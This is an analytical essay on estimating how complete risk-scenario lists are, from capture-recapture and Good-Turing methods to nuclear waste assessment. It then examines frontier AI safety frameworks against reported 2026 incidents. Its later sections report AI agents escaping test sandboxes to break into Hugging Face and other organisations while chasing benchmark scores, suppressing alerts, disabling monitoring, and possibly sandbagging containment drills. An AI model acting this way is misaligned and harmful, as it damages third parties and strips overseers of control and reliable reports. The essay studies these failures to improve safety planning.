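In capture-recapture, biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If many animals in the second batch are marked, the population is probably small.

For scenarios, two teams can each draw up a list without seeing the other's. Suppose that team A lists 40 scenarios, team B lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Team B has then found 60 percent of A's scenarios. If it is equally good at finding the ones A missed, its 30 scenarios are 60 percent of the total:

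estimated total = (A's count × B's count) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

Between them the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 scenarios, so about four are missing.

If the overlap is 28 instead, the estimate falls to about 43. The teams have listed 42, so the list looks almost complete. But the teams may agree so closely because they trained together or started from the same risk register, and in that case the estimate is too low because both teams missed the same scenarios. The estimate is too high when teams divide the work. If one concentrates on natural hazards and the other on sabotage, they might have only 6 scenarios in common, and the formula gives 200.

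Keeping the teams apart does not fully solve this. Suppose there are 80 scenarios, but 30 of them would not occur to anyone on either team. If A finds 80 percent of the other 50 and B finds 60 percent, they list 40 and 30, with an average overlap of 24. The estimate is 50 again, because it covers only the scenarios that people like these could find and leaves out the other 30.

Disagreement between lists is therefore more informative than agreement. If two competent teams working on the same question produce lists with little in common, both lists are probably far from complete. If the lists agree, the teams may have found nearly everything, or they may think alike.

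### Faults in software documents

Software companies have several people check a document, such as a list of requirements, for faults before programmers rely on it. Managers then have to decide whether to order another check, and that decision depends on how many faults remain.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on documents whose faults they already knew. The documents were requirements for a cash machine (29 faults in 17 pages), requirements for a parking garage (27 faults in 16 pages), and specifications for NASA's satellite software. Software professionals at NASA had read them independently. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more readers and compared each group's estimate with the known total.

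The estimates were usually too low. The simple formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. When they aren't, everyone finds the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. With fewer than four readers, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and with three readers even one of the better versions had a typical error of more than 27 percent. With four or five readers, the typical error fell to 5 to 16 percent for versions that allow for some faults being harder to find.

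Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience. Companies that inspect many similar documents can gain that experience, but planners for rare disasters mostly can't. Even in software, there is little evidence about whether the method improves decisions. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a literature review, concludes that most studies evaluated the models and that reports of practical use were still needed.

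Another version uses planted faults. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, they have presumably found 75 percent of the real faults too, so there should be 40 real faults in total. An agency could do the same by withholding some known scenarios and checking whether its planners think of them. But critics cited by Briand and colleagues argue that planted software faults are much easier to find than real ones, which again makes the estimate too low. Withheld scenarios could also be easier to think of than unlisted ones, since someone has already thought of them.

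### Types that have occurred only once

Planners who have a record of events instead of two lists can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ number of events

Suppose an agency has recorded 60 incidents, and six types of incident have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of an unseen type is about 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent. This estimate comes from treating each of the 60 incidents in turn as if it were the latest. Six of them would have been of an unseen type, because no other incident on the record shares their type.

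The estimate is imprecise when there are few events. If three types have occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0 to 21 percent. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the estimate's largest possible average squared error for a given number of events and possible types.

Anne Chao, a statistician, developed an estimator for the number of unseen types. In its simplest form, it uses the types seen once and twice:

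unseen types ≈ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6

This is a minimum. The 10 percent chance of a surprise could come from six unseen types that each make up about 1.7 percent of incidents, or from a hundred that each make up 0.1 percent. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using the record, because most of the types would be missing from it in either case. Neither formula includes damage, so an unseen type that would cause minor damage counts the same as one that would destroy a city.

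The estimates work best when events are plentiful. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzers, which test a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is treated like a captured insect, with its path through the program as its species. In tests of six programs, which used 8.2 months of computing time in total, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This held even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based partly on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

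Google's fuzzing system was producing about 10 trillion inputs a day at the time, while a disaster agency may have records of 60 incidents from several decades. An input that reveals no fault wastes very little computing time, but an agency gets each extra data point from an event it would rather prevent.

### Traffic situations for automated cars

Developers of automated cars record traffic, sort it into types of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, and derive tests from these types. They need to know whether they have recorded enough. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type can always turn up on a real road.

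Coverage is easier to measure than completeness. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp used drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. They treated each of over 100,000 vehicles as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. They also attached 18 labels, including ones for a slower vehicle and a vehicle on the left. Every label occurred at least ten times in every category, so by that measure coverage was 100 percent.

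Another measure is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, which was about 75 percent. In the remaining time, the other vehicles did not fit any category, or there were none nearby. The researchers note that adding one category, for a car with no vehicle ahead of it, would raise the figure to 100 percent. That is a sensible addition, but it shows how much the score depends on how broad the categories are. The researchers deliberately chose measures that can reach 100 percent and left completeness to future work. The recordings contain only cars and trucks, so a database with no pedestrian scenarios could still cover them fully.

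*SCOUT* (2025) presents a way to measure coverage with less computation, by reusing information that a car's navigation software has already produced, and tests the model on 90,000 real driving scenes. The model learns from labels that ultimately depend on human judgements, so it can't show whether the people who designed the labels left something out.

In *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, Celin (2019) tried to estimate what a database of traffic scenarios was missing. The data came from twenty people who drove a fixed 46-kilometre route in the Netherlands, by day and in dry weather. Celin divided the road around their car into twelve cells and defined each scenario type by which cells other vehicles occupied. With up to six other vehicles, there are 2,510 possible combinations. The database's 23,412 observations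 included 616 of them.

Of the 616 combinations, 163 had occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore:

163 ÷ 23,412 = 0.007

So the next observation would have only a 0.7 percent chance of being new, although the drivers had met less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Both figures can be right, because a few common combinations account for most driving. If a company publishes only one of them, its database will seem either nearly complete or barely started, depending on which figure it chooses.

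Celin used three estimators from ecology to predict the total number of combinations:

| | Already seen | Possible combinations | Estimated totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three other vehicles | 294 | 299 | 295, 306 and 307 |
| Up to six other vehicles | 616 | 2,510 | 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494 |

All three estimators came close when the drivers had already seen almost everything. When much was missing, the highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest, implying that the database was anywhere from about a seventh to half complete. Some of the 2,510 combinations may never occur on a real road, so nobody knows the correct answer for six vehicles. Such wide disagreement is a useful warning that the estimators don't have enough data.

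Celin had to assume a finite number of types, while Hauer and colleagues expect new ones to keep appearing. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't depend on which view is right, since it concerns only the next event. Both approaches assume that observations are independent, which is doubtful for twenty people driving the same route.

### When more scenarios would not change the verdict

People who plan underground stores for nuclear waste can't wait for a record of failures. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, distinguish completeness, which means covering everything, from comprehensiveness, which means covering enough to reach a firm conclusion about safety. The same researchers set out a stopping rule in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (2019). Analysts calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability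 that radiation will exceed the permitted dose, and compare them with the highest probability that the regulator accepts:

- If both bounds are below the regulator's limit, the store is safe enough and the analysts can stop.
- If both are above it, the store is not safe enough and they can also stop.
- If the limit lies between them, the set of scenarios is not yet comprehensive.

The bounds come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors in which the probability of each factor's states depends on the factors that influence it. A scenario is one combination of these states. Where experts disagree about a probability, the analysts allow every weighted average of their estimates. Where a probability comes from computer simulations, they use a range that narrows with more runs. An optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest overall probabilities that these ranges allow.

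A small invented example has one factor, a concrete barrier that may decay quickly or slowly. One expert puts the chance of fast decay at 6 percent and another at 25 percent. Simulations suggest that the dose exceeds the limit in 40 to 60 percent of cases with fast decay and in 0 to 10 percent with slow decay:

lower bound = (0.06 × 0.40) + (0.94 × 0) = 2.4 percent

upper bound = (0.25 × 0.60) + (0.75 × 0.10) = 22.5 percent

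If the regulator accepts a 10 percent chance, the analysts can't yet say whether the barrier passes. Suppose further simulations narrow the two ranges to 40–45 percent and 0–1 percent. The upper bound falls to 12 percent, which is still too high. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the experts' disagreement, so the analysts should study the concrete instead of running more simulations. If measurements show that the chance of fast decay is at most 15 percent, the upper bound falls to 7.6 percent and the barrier passes.

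*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, the paper that develops the method, applies it to a much larger example, a store near the surface in Belgium. Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2020), in *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis*, list nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and crack size. Eight of them directly affect whether the dose exceeds the limit, and their states form 576 combinations. Some of the rival assumptions differ greatly. In the milder of two earthquake states, for example, the chance that the blocks holding the waste decay very fast is 29.5 percent on one assumption and 0.1 percent on the other.

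At first the probability of exceeding the dose limit lay somewhere between 0.03 and 99 percent. Simulations narrowed this to between 3.3 and 86 percent, a range only about a sixth smaller. These figures illustrate the method and are not a safety assessment of a real store. If the highest acceptable probability were 10 percent, the narrower range would still not show whether the store was acceptable. If it were 1 percent, the store would fail, because even the lower end of the range is above that. The same set of scenarios can therefore be comprehensive for a strict regulator but not for a lenient one.

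This is a better aim than a complete list, because it tells analysts when to stop and what to study next. But the bounds include only factors that someone has put in the network, just as a capture-recapture estimate leaves out the 30 scenarios nobody could think of. Tosoni and colleagues admit in their 2018 review that some important factors may never reach an expert list, and that workshops tend to favour consensus over diversity. They conclude that planners have to rely on accumulated experience. A margin below the limit gives some protection against omissions. In the barrier example, omitted factors would have to add 2.4 percentage points to change the verdict, and reviewers can discuss whether that is plausible.

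### Which assumptions failed in past disasters

Capture-recapture needs independent teams, and the organisations in several of these disasters were not independent. BP and ExxonMobil had spill plans from the same contractor, so comparing them would have shown close agreement. Scottish officials based their risk assessment on the British one, so comparing those would not have revealed the missing scenarios between influenza and a small outbreak. Ibaraki Prefecture's tsunami map, which led to the higher wall at Tokai Daini, did provide an independent check.

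All the methods also need agreed categories. Hallett's table of past epidemics lists six respiratory pandemics from 1889 to 2009. If influenza caused all six, no type has occurred only once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next pandemic would be a new type is zero. If a coronavirus caused the 1889 pandemic, which is possible, the estimate is one in six. The estimate therefore depends on the disputed cause of a single outbreak, and six events are too few to put much trust in either figure.

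The source of events also has to stay the same. Interest rates were close to zero for most of 2008 to 2022, so a list of bank failures from that period would have been a poor guide to 2023, when rates were much higher. At Fukushima, the earthquakes came from the same trench as before, but the record was too short. An event that happens once every 1,000 years on average has a 67 percent chance of being absent from 400 years of records.

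Estimating unlisted scenarios by counting assumes that nobody is deliberately exploiting what the list leaves out. That is reasonable for rare beetles in a forest, but attackers can choose scenarios that nobody has listed. The hijackers of September 2001 took advantage of the crews' expectation that hijackers wanted to bargain, and a count of earlier hijackings would have been least reliable for the kind of attack they chose. Similarly, in software, Böhme estimates the chance that a fuzzer's next input will reveal something new, whereas a criminal looks for inputs that the fuzzer is unlikely to try. The assumption causes less trouble with natural hazards and ordinary accidents.

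Finally, using frequent small events to judge rare catastrophes means assuming that the small events resemble the catastrophes. That assumption held for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a mild version of the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. It held in part for Blayais, where water reached the basements much as it later did at Fukushima. It failed for SARS and COVID-19. Planners could have counted any number of outbreaks like SARS without learning how much harder a virus is to contain when people without symptoms spread it.

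## The scenarios planned for in AI, and the incidents of 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish lists of the dangers they plan for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) At the end of that month Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had also got into Australian government websites. These incidents were tiny compared with the flooding of a city, but the companies had written their lists beforehand, so anyone can check the incidents against them.

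### The lists in force

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a High and a Critical level of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Five "Research Categories" cover dangers that OpenAI studies but does not yet measure as strictly: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (behaving differently in a safety test, for example by doing badly on purpose), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

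OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the capability behind it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

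These criteria are sensible ways to set priorities, but each one removes some dangers from the list. A danger that nobody knows how to test fails the second criterion. An ordinary break-in at a technology company fails the fourth, because human hackers had been doing that for decades. British officials shortened their own list in a similar way when they left out very unlikely events.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's criteria, and now handles it under other policies. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of risks that September. The list also covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s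 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the company merged the AI research and misalignment domains and still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, three weeks before the company disclosed its own breaches. It covers dangers including chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models with wide access, and automated research. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to describe its risks in regular Risk Reports and publish a roadmap of its safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, welcomes both documents but notes that they largely depend on self-reporting.

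The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May of that year to show how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

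None of these lists has a residual category of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The EU's duty to search comes closest of the current lists, though a company that searches and finds nothing has complied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, went further by making a continuing search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk one of its five elements. The second version instead has a general risk assessment and a promise to review the categories periodically or when the company learns something significant.

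Companies also borrow from each other's lists. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that the policies share components, including capability thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its five criteria draw partly on Meta's framework and that two of its reports parallel Anthropic's.

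### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Few organisations have published accounts of AI crisis exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with private companies. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 specialists from agencies and industry. The agency held a second exercise that autumn, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. Most of the pandemic exercises had weaker follow-up than this, though sharing information remains voluntary.

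Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. People who ran 43 sessions over four years reported that races between the teams tended to destabilise the game, that agreements were hard to keep, and that cybersecurity was very important. The players mostly take part to learn, so nobody has to act on the results.

Robot Insurgency, a game by the think tank RAND, came closer to the events of 2026. Players acted as senior American officials during a series of cyberattacks that might have come from a hostile government or from AI agents outside anyone's control, and their choices depended heavily on which they believed. Attribution was a real problem in July 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation,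 its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it had already done so.

RAND deserves some credit for this, but not much for prediction, since victims of cyberattacks often don't know who attacked them. None of the three exercises centered on an attack caused by an AI company's own test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's. OpenAI says the main model was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. California, which has since sued OpenAI, says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as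 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI partly anticipated the hazard. Its 2025 framework warned about "models that could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards constraining model activity, such as sandboxing". (A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running software.) If such models also had long-range autonomy, the company could lose its ability to track every other risk. Its example of long-range autonomy was a cyberattack that no human directs. OpenAI wrote this fifteen months before the attack, and it describes much of what happened. But autonomy was only a Research Category, with no threshold of its own, and OpenAI described an escape as a threat to its own oversight rather than to the owners of other computers the model might reach.

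OpenAI made the unusual mistake of setting its threshold for severe harm too high, so that the attack on Hugging Face falls far below it. British planners had made the more familiar mistake of expecting too few deaths from a new coronavirus. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its other safety work deals with smaller harms, and it is reasonable to reserve one document for the worst. But a harmless escape can begin with the same steps as a disastrous one, as the incidents with stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did. A plan organised by the size of the damage gives nobody a strong reason to study the harmless escape.

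The assumption about isolation did the most harm. To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI's framework has staff test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. This is a good way to measure capability, but the model is at its most capable and least restrained during the test, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI's chapter on measuring capabilities doesn't cover how to contain the model during testing. The framework does require safeguards against a misaligned model at the High cyber level, but for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test arguably isn't a deployment. One argument it offers that such a model is safe is that the model lacks access to the channels it would need to cause harm.

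The test also did not measure what failed. Fortune (2026) identifies it as ExploitGym, a benchmark on which the models were trying to score well. A high score would have shown that a model could exploit security flaws, which OpenAI wanted to know, but not whether the sandbox held or how soon anyone would notice if it didn't. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had not installed those guardrails where the most dangerous models ran.

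OpenAI had also not acted on earlier findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that this behaviour appeared in the research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. In New Orleans, officials had discussed the missing buses at a workshop but still did not arrange them. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI had connected the signs.

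OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis is mainly about how the agents collaborated. Nobody independent was asked to examine the weeks when nobody acted on the warnings, which matter more for judging the company's planning.

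### Anthropic's tests and the Australian websites

Anthropic traced its three breaches, the first of which occurred in April, to misconfigured tests. Its list of scenarios included sabotage by a model with wide access, but a model attacking a stranger's system because someone set up a test badly is a different scenario, and one that requires a less capable model. The designers of a sandbox may consider how capable a model would have to be to escape, but not whether a colleague might leave it a way out by mistake. About three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, which suggests that Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, were not measuring whether the models stayed inside the sandbox.

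According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The same passages in OpenAI's framework apply, as does the assumption that models under development would stay away from other people's systems. If staff knew about the access at the time, they had a finding and did not act on it. If they did not know, their monitoring had already failed in June. The public record does not show which happened. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting such problems internally, which would be a sensible response in either case.

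### Were these failures of planning at all?

OpenAI and others have offered a milder reading. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the problem they had been set. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. No catastrophe followed, and OpenAI had listed the related dangers. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* partly supports this, reporting that models from Anthropic and Meta had reached real organisations during tests.

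Much of this is true. The frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can say they failed to do so in July. But the absence of malice is not very reassuring, because an agent that breaks into a company just to do well in a test could do so again whenever a test rewards it. "Contained" also understates an attack that reached another company's systems. And if several laboratories made the same mistake, that suggests they shared an assumption, but it does not justify the assumption.

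California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the opposite view. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, and one of 80 known incidents. Those incidents are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not separate cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta also notes in the lawsuit that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are weak evidence that it foresaw this attack, for the same reason that Clarke's tens of thousands of terrorism warnings were weak evidence of foresight. The signs from May onwards are much better evidence because they were specific, recent and inside the company.

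### How OpenAI changed its rules

In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards for that level, and said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached it. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet decided how it would respond to such a model.

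On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was at the Critical level. By 18 August it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI both placed Astra at the Critical level and set out the safeguards it required. This is better than having no standard, but people who write a standard while a finished model is waiting for it will be tempted to ask for safeguards the model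 already has.

Further changes followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes the wider monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood on 18 November. Compared with the framework of April 2025, the main differences are:

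| | April 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Restricted access is one possible argument that a model is safe | No live internet during frontier training, and no reliance on sandboxing alone |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard among several | Covers every reinforcement learning run and test of models at Astra's level or above |
| Safeguards during development | Required at the Critical level | Safety review before each move from research to internal use to release |
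| Outside evaluation | If OpenAI thinks a model warrants it, and where feasible | Four organisations with access to internal systems |

On 29 October, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The new version puts what people intend ahead of the literal wording of their instructions, which is directly relevant to agents that attack a third party to pass a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

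OpenAI has evidence that its new monitoring system works. When staff replayed the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because the people who built the system already knew what the incident looked like. A real test came in September, when a model in a supposedly isolated environment reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. That is a large improvement on July, but the sandbox had failed again, and OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days.

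Adding monitoring to isolation helps most if the two fail independently. Suppose that a model escapes in one test in 50, and that the monitor misses one escape in 50. An unnoticed escape then happens once in 2,500 tests. But if half of the models that escape can also switch off the monitor, the chance becomes:

0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.0102

That is about one test in 98. In October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A capable agent can disable safeguards, much as the closed valve cut off both sprinkler pumps.

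OpenAI now rehearses an event it had assumed would not happen. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is closer to a field exercise than a tabletop exercise because the models make real attempts, although they do so on OpenAI's behalf. Unlike a fire drill, the exercise has the weakness that a model could hold back, which would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. OpenAI lists this behavior, known as sandbagging, among the dangers.

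Outsiders may be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a much wider task than examining one week in July. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

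## How complete a scenario set for AI can be shown to be

The outside evaluators who now have access to OpenAI's systems can check whether its monitoring works, but someone still has to decide which failures to look for. Safety engineers have methods for judging whether a list of failures is complete, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI. Nobody has shown that a scenario set for a general-purpose AI system is complete, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can. Developers can support a narrower claim about how often one system doing one kind of work will fail in a way they haven't seen before.

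### Trees, taxonomies and control diagrams

Fault trees and HAZOP studies begin with a design whose parts have known functions. An AI model is harder to divide up this way because its engineers design how it learns but not what it learns, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. The paper has assessors go through every category of a fixed scheme but warns them not to rely on hazard analysis alone.

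Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, concede that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They sample the possibilities with a taxonomy whose four main categories are the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it can affect. Assessors take one item at a time, such as expertise in cybersecurity, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if that item rose to the highest plausible level. The researchers aim for broad coverage in the upper three of the taxonomy's five levels but offer the specific hazards at the bottom only as examples for assessors to extend.

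Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set fault trees and HAZOP aside. Fault trees trace harm to a part that fails, whereas people could gradually lose control of an AI agent while every part works as intended. They applied three other methods to an imaginary developer whose staff use an agent to write code, and based its safeguards on what real companies have published:

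- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing pieces. It produced about 50 findings. For example, the published rules name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it.
- STPA, the method that checks each control action, showed how an order to shut down an agent could come too late, because an alert was stuck in a queue or staff were waiting for approval.
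- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ordinary variations that add up. Under pressure of work, staff might loosen several safeguards at once, or a new model might arrive overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

The study came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can be compared with a real event. Its scenario of a shutdown that comes too late fits the attack fairly well. But its diagram shows a single AI agent, whereas many took part in the attack. The diagram also stops at the edge of the developer's own organisation, which the attack crossed. The researchers were studying a coding agent, not a cybersecurity test, and had warned that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. They call their results candidates rather than a complete list.

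Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is even harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, found no objective criterion for when a scenario set is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack methods. If the scenarios cover only part of the danger, the total risk calculated from them is a lower bound, which is good enough for comparing two safeguards but not for declaring a system safe.

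The numbers within each scenario can also be misleading. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and most analysts assume none are. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The safety team in the warehouse example made the same mistake when it treated its two pumps as independent.

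### Counting new failures in repeated tests

Counting methods have produced more definite results, because testers can run an AI system thousands of times. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the Good-Turing approach to help developers decide when to stop testing:

1. Draw a task at random from the kind of work the system will do after release.
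2. Run the system and check whether it failed.
3. If it failed, decide whether the failure is of a new kind.
4. Recalculate an upper bound on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure.
5. Stop when the bound falls below a limit chosen in advance.

A developer can do the third step without a finished taxonomy, for example by counting a failure as new if none of the fixes made so far would have prevented it.

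The fourth step needs a special kind of bound because developers check the result repeatedly and stop when they like it. If each of 20 checks had an independent 5 percent chance of giving a bound that was too low, the chance of at least one such error would be 64 percent. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the developer checks. It was also tighter than the Good-Turing bounds they compared it with on records of real coding-agent sessions.

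A simpler calculation shows how much such a bound is worth. If a new kind of failure occurred in 0.1 percent of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 random sessions would be:

0.999^3,000 = 0.05

A developer who sees no failures of an unknown kind in about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions can be 95 percent confident that their rate is below 0.1 percent. At a million sessions a day, that still allows up to 1,000 such failures daily. A misnamed file and an attack on another company also count equally toward this rate.

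In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the difference in scale between testing and deployment for behaviours that a developer can name, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The method is very useful for dangers that developers have already listed, but it can't identify any they have left out.

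The bound also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates what share of a system's work falls into situations with too few examples to learn from. One set of recordings from motion sensors worn on the body covered 14 activities, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement turned these into 78 situations, and that share rose. When the same recordings were divided still more finely, about 95 percent of the work fell into situations with fewer than five examples. A developer could likewise treat "deleted something important" as one kind of failure or as twenty, which would change the bound.

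### Taxonomies and incident databases as data

An analyst could count the dangers people have already written down instead of relying on test results. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes the largest collection, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT compiled from other people's frameworks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reports that the collection has grown to more than 1,600 risks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The frameworks cover an average of 8 subdomains each, ranging from 1 to 20. Only 7 percent of them include risks from interactions between AI agents, which played a large part in July.

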